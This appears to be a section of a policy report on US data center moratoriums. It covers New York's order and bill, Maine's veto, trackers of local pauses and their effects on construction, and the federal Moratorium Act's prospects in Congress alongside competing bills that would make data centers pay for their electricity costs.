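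New York has been late with a study like this before. In 2022 Hochul signed a two-year pause on air permits for fossil-fuel power plants that host cryptocurrency mining. The law also required a study of mining's environmental effects, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law group that supported it. A month before the pause ended, Earthjustice complained in *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* that the state still hadn't produced the study. Because that pause had a fixed end, the delay helped the miners. Under the 2026 order, a late study would prolong the pause and hurt developers, unless Hochul revoked the order.

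Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, told Randolph (2026), in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*, that data and transparency are the hardest part of the new study, because figures for individual sites are often secret or inconsistent. The Energy Department reports in the Moratorium Act would help with that. Eric Sjöstedt of Virginia Tech warned against a "blanket solution", since a site's effects depend on its location, power source and cooling. Southern Nevada's water authority has backed a moratorium that fits this advice because it covers only evaporative cooling in new commercial and industrial buildings. Companies can still build data centers that use other cooling methods.

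### New York projects since July

The order is less than five months old, so it is too early to say how much construction it has prevented. According to Judge (2026), in *New York's data center pause may set a global precedent*, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centers to the state's grid, about 30% of its existing 41 GW of capacity. Some of those projects would probably not have gone ahead even without the order.

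The effect on each project depends on its size and permits. TeraWulf, which runs the Lake Mariner campus, says it has all the permits for its expansions there. Webull's *The $3.5 Billion Reason TeraWulf Stock Is in Focus Today* reports that the brokerage Needham agreed that 600 MW of signed capacity looked safe but thought a second site, in Lansing, could face uncertainty. TeraWulf's chief executive described the pause as good for firms that already had their infrastructure.

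Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers* reports that the order doesn't apply to DataBank's project in Orangetown because it is under 50 MW, though the town required a deeper review of its own. Greenidge, a bitcoin mine at a gas plant in the Finger Lakes, is seeking to become a data center despite the order, according to *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026). The order covers construction and expansion, so whether Greenidge can convert may depend on which new permits it needs.

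Local opposition has a clearer record of stopping projects. By mid-August, developers had canceled three of eight recently proposed projects in the state after local resistance, and only one had won approval, according to Judge. One developer dropped a 1 GW campus when the town of East Fishkill imposed a three-year moratorium.

### The stricter New York bill

New York's legislature passed a moratorium on 4 June. The Responsible Data Center Development Act would place a one-year halt on state permits for data centers of 20 MW or more and create separate electricity and water rates for large ones. Developers would also have to pay prevailing wages and fund a benefits program for the host community, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

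Hochul issued her order instead of acting on the bill, which a member of her staff called complicated. The bill was still pending in December because New York's legislature can wait months before formally sending a bill to the governor. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, spoke at a rally on 2 December as the bill was on its way to Hochul, and that lawmakers said the order didn't go far enough.

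The bill covers smaller projects than the order does, but its pause is shorter. If Hochul signed it and kept her order, a 30 MW project could get its permits after a year, while a 60 MW project might still be waiting for the study. The bill's permanent rules on rates and wages would probably matter more than its pause, because they would apply to any data centers built afterwards.

### Maine's veto

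Maine nearly imposed a moratorium before New York did. In April 2026 its legislature passed a bill, L.D. 307, to halt data centers larger than 20 MW until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat who was running for the US Senate, vetoed it on 24 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

In her office's announcement, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, Governor Janet Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" given the effects of massive data centers in other states, and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a single project in the town of Jay. A developer there planned to spend $550 million turning a closed mill into a data center. The mill accounted for an estimated 22% of the town's tax base when it shut in 2023.

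The Jay project was under contract and had several permits, but the bill would still have stopped it because it covered projects already permitted and under active development, according to w.media's *Maine’s Governor vetoes LD 307 bill that halts new data center development*. Mills expected the project to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. That forecast works out to $5.5 million per permanent job, much better than the $20 million at Meta's Louisiana site. She also argued that reusing the mill's buildings, water supply and power connections would avoid the harms the bill was meant to prevent.

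Nearly all Democratic legislators had voted for the moratorium, but supporters fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override Maine Governor Janet Mills's veto. Mills instead set up an advisory council to study data centers, according to her office's *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*. She also signed a law barring data centers from the state's business tax incentives.

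Maine would have had the country's first statewide moratorium if its bill had exempted a single project in the town of Jay. The Moratorium Act could face the same obstacle, because it also has no exemption for projects under way. It would affect towns like Jay in many states, and each town's two senators and representative could ask for an exemption.

### The number of local moratoriums

Nobody keeps an official count of local moratoriums, and totals published since July range from 54 to 632. Much of the difference comes from what each tracker counts:

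- The Bipartisan Policy Center identified 54 local data center moratoriums in a July report, according to S&P Global.
- The National League of Cities found 76 local governments that had at least attempted a moratorium or permanent ban, most of them successfully, as described in Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).
- GatherGov, a company that searches the records of local government meetings, listed 632 jurisdictions in September. Adhikari (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, included places at any stage, even those where residents had only asked for a pause. Just 295 had adopted or extended one.
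- Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, counted 603 restrictions that local governments adopted between January 2017 and October 2026. These include some measures other than moratoriums, and one county can have several, because its cities and townships can each pass their own.

The two lowest totals are almost certainly too low. A Georgia Tech tracker found almost 40 local governments with moratoriums in Georgia alone, which would be more than half of the League's national figure. Miklian's count is probably the best guide to the scale, although the data's compilers had flagged 234 of the 603 records for further checking. The restrictions are spread over 445 counties, about one in seven nationwide, and 534 of them date from 2026.

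Most moratoriums run for 6 to 12 months, according to Moratorium Nation (2026), the database Miklian used. It also covers pauses on solar farms and other projects. Some moratoriums are longer, such as the 18-month one that Montgomery County, Maryland, approved for data centers of 25 MW or more. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* recommends at least 180 days, so that officials have time to notify residents and hear from them.

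### What followed when local pauses ended

Few local moratoriums have ended, because most are new. Of the 603 restrictions Miklian counted, 502 were active in their original form and local governments had extended another 46. Another 19 had expired, officials had rescinded six, and other rules had replaced 30. WilmerHale notes that many moratoriums lapse once permanent standards exist, so an expiry isn't necessarily a failure.

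Some pauses led to ordinary regulation. Coweta County, Georgia, began a 180-day moratorium in May 2025 and replaced it with a permanent data center ordinance, according to Moratorium Nation's *Georgia Moratoria*.

Other pauses became bans. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year, then permanently banned those larger than 12,500. A New York town with a proposed site in Freeville adopted zoning that defines data centers but doesn't list them as an allowed use, which appears to prohibit them, according to Moratorium Nation's *New York Moratoria*. People who fear that a temporary national freeze would become permanent can point to these cases, though local officials chose the permanent rules.

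Hill County, Texas, kept its moratorium for only two weeks, withdrawing it after a developer sued for $100 million. The developer had invested nearly $1 million in its project, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). County commissioners replaced the pause with a checklist of requirements for developers. County Judge Shane Brassell still called the moratorium a success and thought the checklist was legally sounder, according to Texas Tribune's *Texas county rescinds its data center moratorium after $100 million lawsuit* (2026). The threat of such a large claim can matter more to a small county than the claim's merits, but the federal government could afford to fight the case.

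### Effects on construction

Miklian also tested whether local restrictions reduced construction. He compared 110 projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement with 788 other projects. By October 2026, developers had started building 16% of the 110 projects and 47% of the others.

Much of that gap is due to timing, since developers had announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026 and had less time to start them. After Miklian adjusted for announcement date and size, the gap shrank to about 8 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from 17 points fewer starts to 2 points more, so the restrictions may have had a moderate effect or none.

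It is also unclear how many cancellations the restrictions caused. Developers had canceled 24 of the 110 projects, but ten of those cancellations were recorded before the restriction, so it can't have caused them. Trouble with financing or grid connections can also end a project, whatever the county does.

The effect is weak probably in part because many restrictions don't cover the project that provoked them. Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for sites of 20 MW or more for 180 days but let two projects already seeking permits continue. Independence, Missouri, exempted a project by the AI cloud company Nebius that was already under review. Charlotte, North Carolina, exempted existing projects when it adopted a 150-day pause in June.

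This could also explain why developers had started 17 of 71 projects in counties where residents had organized before the restriction, but only one of 39 in counties with no recorded opposition. Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something concrete to oppose, but also exempts the project from a later moratorium on new applications. The explanation is plausible, though it depends on four databases that certainly missed some protests and campaigns.

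More than half of the counties with restrictions, 256 of 445, had no recorded data center project. Their moratoriums are precautions that haven't stopped any projects yet, though they may discourage developers from choosing those counties.

### Whether developers moved elsewhere

It is still unclear whether local moratoriums prevent data centers or just move them. Miklian's data don't yet distinguish abandoned projects from relocated ones, and the individual cases are inconclusive. In March, a developer withdrew its plan for a site near Apex, North Carolina, because its timetable didn't suit the town's process. It said it might revisit the project if the town's zoning allowed data centers (Bae, 2026, *Data center developer pulls back from Apex for now*). The withdrawal delayed the project, but nobody has shown that the data center moved elsewhere.

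The clearest example of relocation is Singapore, which paused new data centers in 2019. Over the following years, developers built heavily just across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor. The Moratorium Act's export ban is meant to prevent similar relocation on a larger scale.

Moratoriums show signs of spreading, which would make relocation within the United States harder. In an ordinary month, about one county in 900 adopts its first restriction. Miklian found five adoptions in 54 monthly observations of counties where a neighbor had recently acted and the same opposition group worked in both. That rate is much higher, but the adjusted estimate was inconclusive because there were so few cases.

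A local ban can't protect residents from higher electricity costs caused by data centers elsewhere. A woman quoted by Spotlight PA (2026) said people in Prince George's County, Maryland, pay higher electricity rates because of data centers in neighboring Virginia. She wanted national regulation because "the grid doesn't know what jurisdiction you're in", and both places do share a grid operator, PJM. Her argument is a good one for national rules on electricity costs, but it doesn't show that a national halt to construction is needed.

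### Governors and statewide pauses

State legislatures, which can't act as fast as governors, have mostly been unwilling to impose moratoriums. Lawmakers in 15 states had debated bills by July, but none had become law. Judge counts seven that failed outright and seven more that had stalled.

In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott acted without the legislature, directing the state's utility regulator and grid operator to pause approvals for data centers seeking grid connections until they had audited every application. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* dates the pause to 3 August, while Hawking's account puts the announcement in September. Texas has since lifted the pause. After imposing it, Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium of her own.

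Hinojosa could probably use the same method after she takes office in January. A renewed pause on grid connections would affect many proposals, because Texas has connection requests often put at about 474 GW, although developers could build only a fraction of that. The pause wouldn't stop data centers that run on their own gas turbines, and a ban on construction would probably need the legislature.

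PBS News attributed a hard line on data centers to the governors-elect of Ohio and Georgia, but that could mean a statewide pause or just an end to tax breaks, so it is too early to count either governor-elect as a supporter of a moratorium.

A governor's pause is also easier to undo than a law. A successor can revoke it, and courts may limit it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists several unsettled questions about Hochul's order, including whether a governor has authority to suspend permit processing and whether developers who have already invested heavily have vested rights under New York law.

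### The case for rules without a pause

*Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argues that a moratorium can quiet local resistance for a while but won't reduce demand for computing power or slow projects already under way. It calls instead for more disclosure, agreements that guarantee benefits to host communities, and mandatory protection for ratepayers. It also warns that broadly written long-term bans could threaten the digital economy.

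Brookings thinks a moratorium can work if officials use the time to collect data, hold public meetings and negotiate with companies. New York's order meets that standard fairly well because it requires a study, public hearings and a guide to community benefits. The Moratorium Act meets it less well because it sets no process or timetable for Congress. Part of Brookings' criticism doesn't apply to the federal bill, which would stop projects already under way.

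April Berg, a Democratic state legislator in Washington who helped pass an income tax on millionaires, opposes data center moratoriums. In July, she told a meeting of state lawmakers that data centers "are not going away" and urged them to write smart regulations, according to Skibell (2026) in *Meet the progressive Democrat bucking data center moratoriums*. She joked that anyone who emails her to complain about data centers should deliver the message by hand, since email depends on them.

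The joke is a weak argument, because a moratorium leaves existing data centers running and a person can use email and still oppose another gigawatt campus. Berg argues more persuasively that construction will resume after any pause, so a state needs good permanent rules with or without a moratorium.

The best reply to Berg comes from Berg's own state, Washington, where a bill to regulate data centers failed in the Senate earlier in 2026. Companies including Amazon and Microsoft had lobbied intensely against the bill, House Bill 2515, according to *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (Sundberg, 2026). Because no moratorium was in force, the companies could keep building after the bill died. On 30 November Governor Bob Ferguson said he would try again for the most comprehensive data center regulations in the country, but without a moratorium. A coalition of environmental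 and economic justice groups wants a three-year moratorium as well.

Supporters of a pause also argue that delay is useful. David Lapp, who represents residential ratepayers as Maryland's People's Counsel, told Spotlight PA that delaying development gives the state more time to close regulatory gaps that expose households to data centers' costs. This argument is more persuasive where regulators are already writing the rules than where nobody is working on them.

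Some state and local governments have succeeded in regulating data centers without a moratorium. Washington ended a tax exemption for replacement equipment earlier in 2026, saving the state around $50 million a year, and Governor Bob Ferguson plans to end another worth $25 million. At least 28 city and county governments have passed data center ordinances, according to Route Fifty, and St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits from one developer. These are mostly tax changes, zoning rules and one-off deals, whereas Washington's failed bill dealt with harder subjects, such as who pays for electricity.

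New York and Washington should soon provide a useful comparison. Both states want to make data centers cover their own electricity costs, but only New York has a pause. If Washington passes strong rules in its next session while New York is still working on its study, Berg's position will look much better.

### Differences from the federal bill

| Measure | Size covered | When it ends | Projects under way |
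|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium Act | Over 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling, or any size if used for AI at scale | When Congress passes the required laws and expressly ends it | Must stop |
| New York order | 50 MW or more | When the state finishes its study | Continue if the state application was complete |
| New York bill | 20 MW or more | After one year | No new state permits |
| Maine bill (vetoed) | Over 20 MW | November 2027 | Must stop |
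| Birmingham, Alabama | 20 MW or more | After 180 days | Two projects in permitting continue |

State bills set very different size thresholds for the data centers they cover. Those listed in the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* range from 1 MW in Virginia to 100 MW in Oklahoma. A threshold based only on power gives developers a reason to build just below it, and the law firm Davis Polk has already advised clients to consider whether they can restructure projects to fall under New York's 50 MW threshold. The federal bill would make that harder because it also considers what a data center is used for.

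New York's order is the closest match to the federal bill in timing, since both last until a task is completed. But New York's task is a study, which one state department can finish without winning a vote. The Virginia bill instead proposed a halt until utilities had met all pending connection requests or until July 2028.

The hardest choice is whether to exempt projects already under way. Exempting them, as Birmingham and Independence did, can spare the data centers residents most want to stop, but Maine's moratorium failed because it included them. Hochul's order took effect the day she signed it, so developers had no chance to rush their applications through. A federal bill could take months to pass, and if it exempted projects under way, developers would use that time to start construction and qualify. Congress could prevent this by exempting only sites where construction had begun before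 the bill was introduced.

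## Votes in Congress and the competing federal bills

Congress is very unlikely to enact the Moratorium Act before January 2029. Few members have endorsed a national halt, Democratic leaders have avoided backing one, and President Trump can veto the bill. A law that makes data centers pay more of their own power costs has a much better chance, because both parties already support some version of that idea.

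### The votes a moratorium needs

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US SB4214* (2026), showed in late August that neither the House nor the Senate version of the Moratorium Act had moved since its referral to committee. Unless the bill passes before Congress ends, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez will have to reintroduce it and collect cosponsors again.

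Supporters would need 218 House votes if all 435 members voted. The House bill had nine cosponsors in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and reportedly had 20 by early November. Counting Ocasio-Cortez, who introduced it, that is 21 declared supporters, just under a tenth of a majority. Adam Hamawy, a member-elect who joined the November press conference, would not raise that total because he will take the New Jersey seat of Bonnie Watson Coleman, a retiring original cosponsor.

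Members often vote for bills they never cosponsored, so the cosponsor count understates support. Data Center Watch, using a broader measure, counted 61 winners who had backed some kind of ban or moratorium. If the winners of the 77 undecided races supported such measures at the same rate, they would add about 12 more. The total would still be only about a third of a House majority, even though it includes senators and supporters of purely local pauses.

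Passing the bill would be harder in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate. Because Vice President JD Vance breaks ties, Democrats need at least 51 seats to control the chamber. With exactly 51 seats and every Democrat in support, the bill would need nine Republican votes, and one fewer for each extra Democratic seat. Josh Hawley is the only Republican senator who has called for a federal moratorium, and he has his own conditions. Sanders also has to persuade most of his own side. Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026), another tracker, listed no cosponsors for his bill, and the bill reportedly still had none in early November.

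If the bill passed both chambers, Trump could veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. With 51 Democrats, the Senate override would also need 16 Republican votes.

A Senate majority can abolish the 60-vote requirement, as some Democrats have long wanted. That wouldn't help this bill while Trump is president, because a bill that passed with 51 votes would be 16 short of the 67 needed to override his veto.

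A moratorium therefore has no realistic chance before January 2029, and then only if the next president supports it. US AI data centers could draw about 20 GW in mid-2026 and, at the 50% annual growth assumed earlier, about 55 GW by January 2029. A freeze starting then would leave the industry with nearly three times as much capacity as one starting in mid-2026.

### Party leaders and committee chairs

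Democratic leaders, who decide which bills reach the floor in the new Congress, have avoided endorsing a moratorium. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, distanced himself from the idea after Frank Pallone endorsed it in June, but left himself some room to change his mind. "That's certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment," he said, according to Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*.

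Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, was clearer. He told union leaders in July that his caucus wanted data centers to pay their fair share, but "we have not said, 'Don't build data centers'" (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). His audience partly explains this, because building trades unions want the work and Democrats depend on unions for money and volunteers.

Pallone's position is softer than his endorsement suggested. In line to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee, he told Siegel in July that he would first seek "federal guardrails": pollution rules, standards for where developers can build, and protection for ratepayers. If Congress couldn't agree on those, he said, a moratorium was a real possibility. Pallone would let construction continue while Congress tried to write the rules, whereas Sanders wants it stopped until they are written.

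Pallone described the two approaches as much the same, but his puts far less pressure on companies. They lose nothing unless the talks fail and a moratorium then passes. Companies can judge the chances of that, and Trump would almost certainly veto the bill, so the threat won't worry them much.

The threat seems to have led to some talks with technology companies. Over four months, Pallone's staff met with Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and SpaceXAI to ask about energy use, environmental effects and commitments to local communities. Pallone said he had changed his mind about a moratorium because of his district in central New Jersey, where about half a dozen towns had recently imposed moratoriums or rejected a major project.

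As chair, Pallone could schedule hearings and a committee vote on the Moratorium Act, although the House version also went to the Foreign Affairs Committee because of its export ban. He might not have the votes in his own committee. Kathy Castor of Florida, one of its senior Democrats, said she understood his position but didn't support it: "I don't think you can say, 'We're going to just stop everything now.'" Two weeks after the election, Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy* that Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the committee's Republican chairman until January, remained firmly opposed to a pause.

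The Senate version faces a similar problem in the Commerce Committee, whose senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, has dismissed the idea of a moratorium.

If 218 House members sign a discharge petition, they can bypass their leaders and force a floor vote on a bill that a committee has not approved. But the petition needs as many signatures as the bill needs votes to pass, and signers have to defy their leaders in public.

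Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, is better placed than most supporters to help bring the moratorium to a vote. But the Speaker chooses most of the committee's majority members and expects them to follow the leadership's plans, so McGovern probably couldn't force a vote on his own. He could help a great deal once Democratic leaders agreed to one.

Voters are more willing to restrict data centers than their representatives are. About six in ten Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, support limiting the number of new ones, according to Associated Press' *Data center bill falls short in Senate as lawmakers take final votes* (2026). A limit is milder than a complete halt, but the result is national and comes closer to Sanders's claim about public opinion than the poll he cited in August. Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* noted in June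 that AI companies have spent heavily through political groups to help friendly candidates. That spending may make some lawmakers more cautious about restrictions than their voters are.

Trump has shown no sign of wanting a halt. He has said that only communities intent on being "backwards and poor" would resist data centers, according to *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026). But he has been willing to put some pressure on the industry over electricity costs.

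### Spending bills as another route

Congress has to fund the government every year, so lawmakers often attach unrelated policies to spending bills that a president would be reluctant to veto. Supporters of a moratorium could try to attach it to one of these bills.

Democrats could write the whole Moratorium Act into a spending bill. House rules generally forbid new law in such bills, but the House can waive that rule, and McGovern's committee writes the waivers. The bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. If he refused to sign, Democratic leaders would be shutting down parts of the government over a policy they haven't endorsed, so this seems far-fetched.

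The more practical method is a rider, a clause that bars an agency from spending money on a particular activity. Riders can last for decades if Congress keeps renewing them, as it has every year since 1976 with one that restricts federal funding of abortion. Chellie Pingree, the likely chair of the House subcommittee that funds the Interior Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), could propose a rider that stops the department from leasing federal land for data centers, or one that stops the EPA from relaxing pollution rules for them. Cohen reports that the Trump administration is trying to end public disclosure of data centers' air pollution, and a rider to block that would be an obvious choice.

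Riders control what federal agencies do, but most data centers stand on private land and depend on state and local approvals, so a rider couldn't stop companies from building them. A rider would also expire with the spending bill, usually after a year, and the bill would need 60 votes in the Senate.

Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass some tax and spending measures with a simple majority. But Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their purpose, which would almost certainly rule out a construction ban. A tax on electricity used by new AI data centers might qualify. Such a tax could slow construction somewhat and raise money for households, though Trump would still have to sign it.

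### Bills to make data centers pay

By June, members of Congress had introduced more than a dozen bills in three months to restrict data centers or study their effects, Axios found. One, from Pennsylvania Republican Rob Bresnahan, would limit companies' power to sue towns that reject their applications and would withhold federal tax incentives from developers that don't sign a binding agreement on benefits for the community.

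The most important bills competing with a moratorium address electricity costs. They build on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which seven companies made at the White House in March. In July, Trump extended the pledge to governors, state legislators, developers and power providers, according to tED Magazine's *Trump Administration Expands Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and the main dispute in Congress is over how much of it should become law.

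| Bill | Sites covered | Main requirement | Main backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340) | 100 MW or more, as introduced | States must consider making large customers pay for upgrades | Most of the House, nearly all Republican senators, Trump |
| GRID Act | 20 MW or more | New data centers must get their power off the grid | Hawley and Richard Blumenthal |
| GRID Savings Act (S. 5199) | 150 MW or more at one grid connection | Large customers must pay for certain grid upgrades | Martin Heinrich and other Senate Democrats |

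A typical AI-focused data center, at about 120 MW, is large enough to be covered by the first two bills but too small for the GRID Savings Act. All three bills will also lapse in January, so the House will have to vote again on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which it has already passed.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Castor led the Ratepayer Protection Act in the House. As introduced, it covered any site or campus with peak demand of at least 100 MW, according to *H.R. 9340 (119th) Bill Overview* (2026) from PolicySoup, a site that summarizes legislation. The bill set out a standard under which utilities would recover the full extra cost of the power plants, transmission lines and local wires needed to serve such a site. Utilities would also have to get financial guarantees before they started building.

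State regulators would have to consider the standard but could decide against adopting it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026) would add it as number 22 on the list of policies that regulators must formally consider under a 1978 law, the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act. Regulators would have one year to begin considering it and two years to finish.

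The House passed the bill 417 to 3 in September. Jon Husted, the Ohio Republican who led the effort in the Senate, tried to pass it there without a recorded vote on 17 September, but a Democrat objected, and a single objection is enough to block that procedure. The bill failed again on 30 September, when it received 57 votes to 43, three short of the 60 it needed. Four Democrats voted for it: Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Warnock had called for a much stronger measure, a moratorium in Georgia, the month before.

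Schumer called the bill "toothless" and said Democrats wanted to make data centers cover their costs "by law, not by suggestion or hope or whim". John Thune, the Republican majority leader, accused Democrats of denying his party a win before an election. Both had a point. The bill was weak, but it had been just as weak when nearly every House Democrat voted for it, and the Associated Press noted that Democrats knew its passage could help Husted keep his seat.

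Husted lost anyway, so Democrats no longer have that reason to block the bill. The Senate could still pass it in December if three more Democrats changed their votes, and Newsweek reports that Trump would have signed it. But Democrats will soon be able to write their own version, and have little reason to accept this one.

The bill would probably change less than its name suggests. Beer and colleagues found that utilities have already adopted dozens of special rates for large customers. Many states that were going to act have already done so, and a reluctant state could hold its hearings and then do nothing. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, the last states would finish considering it in early 2029.

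The financial guarantees are the most useful part because they would cover the cost of equipment a utility built for a data center that never opened.

### The GRID Act

Hawley and Blumenthal's Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act is the toughest of the three. New data centers that demand at least 20 MW could not connect to the grid, according to Edwards, and would have to use separate sources of power. Existing data centers would have ten years to find another supply, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office. Consumers would have first priority on the grid, and operators would have to disclose their current and future utility use.

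For a developer without access to its own power, the GRID Act would work like a moratorium. A 120 MW site can't rely on only 120 MW of gas turbines, because turbines break down and need maintenance. If each turbine produced 20 MW, the owner might buy eight, running six and keeping two in reserve. Large companies could afford the spare turbines, though they would have to wait for equipment in short supply, and smaller developers might give up.

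The GRID Act would keep new data centers off the grid, which would address the main cause of higher electricity bills in the mid-Atlantic, where demand has grown faster than the supply of power plants. Only the Moratorium Act would do this as directly. But Hawley's office goes too far in claiming that the GRID Act would guarantee no increase in consumer prices due to data centers. Off-grid gas plants would burn the same fuel as the plants that supply households, and heavy demand could raise its price.

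Moving existing data centers off the grid could also raise bills, because fewer customers would share the fixed costs. If the 230 MW data center in the earlier example left while the utility was still paying for its equipment, the remaining customers' fixed cost would rise from 9.2 to 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. Ten years would give utilities time to recover some of the money, and growth elsewhere might replace some of the lost sales.

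People who live near data centers would have mixed feelings about this bill. It would make on-site gas generation much more common, and the summary from Hawley's office lists no pollution limits. Pallone, who wants rules on diesel generators, would probably insist on such limits.

### The GRID Savings Act

The Guarding Ratepayers from Increased Demand-costs Savings Act is the most likely starting point for Senate Democrats. Its sponsor, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, is the senior Democrat on the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. Before the election, he said the bill would be a top priority if he became chair, according to E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*.

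The bill would apply to customers with a requested or peak demand of at least 150 MW "behind a single point of interconnection", according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section*. It would give the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power transmission, authority over how these customers connect to the grid. FERC would then write rules requiring them to pay for certain necessary grid upgrades.

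The committee's Democrats said in *Heinrich Introduces Legislation to Ensure Large Users of Electricity Pay* that the largest new users should follow the same basic rules that have applied to new power plants for two decades. The owner of a new wind farm generally has to pay for the grid work needed to connect it, and Heinrich argues that a company adding equally large demand should do the same.

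The definition leaves an obvious loophole. Read literally, it might not cover a 300 MW campus with three separate 100 MW connections. The Ratepayer Protection Act, as introduced, adds up demand across a campus, and the Moratorium Act treats adjoining sites with one owner as a single site. Heinrich could borrow either approach, and could also lower the threshold to cover a typical AI data center.

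Heinrich's bill would create a path to quicker connection for customers that fund the upgrades, according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. That could be worth far more to developers than the upgrades cost. The Carnegie Endowment estimated that a year's delay costs a large site more than $500 million. If that is right, its owner would be willing to pay $100 million for wires to open a year sooner. The bill could therefore speed up the construction that Sanders wants to stop.

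It would also shift power from the states to Washington. FERC had already begun to move in this direction by issuing orders to grid operators in June, according to NACo's *US Senate Energy and Natural Resources Ranking Member Introduces Legislation* (2026). Some state regulators and Republicans would probably resist a further shift, even if they agreed that data centers should pay.

### What these bills would achieve compared with a freeze

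The three bills would do much less than a freeze to address concerns about AI itself. None of them would require safety approval for AI products, protect workers from automation, or share AI companies' wealth. Only the GRID Act would substantially slow the growth of computing power, though as a side effect.

The comparison is closer on electricity bills and depends on what is raising costs. Rules about who pays for power lines affect only the cost of those lines. In the Texas projections by Zhou and colleagues, making data centers cover all the added transmission charges would save a household about $4.50 of the $14 monthly increase. The rest came from higher wholesale prices, which the GRID Savings Act wouldn't change unless it also brought more power plants online.

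The same limit applies to capacity prices in the mid-Atlantic. The extra money households pay there isn't for any particular upgrade, so a regulator can't simply charge it to a data center. The Ratepayer Protection Act's standard does include generation, but it works better in states where utilities own their plants than in states where they buy power in a market. To protect households there, Congress would need to require data centers to bring new power supplies or to cut their demand when the grid is short of power. The GRID Act imposes an extreme version of the first requirement.

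A freeze would prevent further growth in demand everywhere, including places where spare capacity means a new data center might lower other people's electricity bills. The payment bills let those projects go ahead. They also preserve construction jobs and the property taxes that some counties depend on, which is why unions and many Democrats prefer them. But they do little about water, noise or diesel exhaust, so Pallone would need other legislation to get everything he wants.

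Congress could enact both Sanders's freeze and Heinrich's payment law, since the two don't conflict. The Moratorium Act itself requires Congress to protect consumers' bills before construction resumes. But passing a payment law first would weaken the coalition for a halt. A senator like Hawley, whose stated condition is protection from rate increases, could consider that condition met and stop supporting a halt.

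### Plans for the new Congress

By early December, nobody had published a complete Democratic plan. Sanders intends to reintroduce the moratorium in January. Pallone and Heinrich set out their priorities before the election, and both start with regulation. Cohen counts Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, among the party's presidential hopefuls. Khanna has offered a resolution for a data center "bill of rights" as an alternative to Ocasio-Cortez's bill. Such resolutions usually state principles without creating enforceable law, so Khanna's would mainly give Democrats something other than a moratorium to support.

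Siegel judged in July that aggressive regulation was unlikely to become law under a divided government. That is probably still true of strict pollution and siting rules, but a mandatory payment law looks more achievable. In September, 57 senators voted for a voluntary version, and most of the other 43 belonged to a party whose leader said he wanted a mandatory one. Trump would struggle to explain vetoing a law that made companies do what they promised him at the White House, though he could object to giving FERC more power or to a threshold that covered too many sites.

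The moratorium could become a stronger bargaining tool as January 2029 approaches. A company that chooses a site in 2027 may not finish building until after the next presidential election. If a leading candidate promised to sign a freeze that stopped half-built projects, that company would have a reason to support Pallone's rules while Trump could still sign them.
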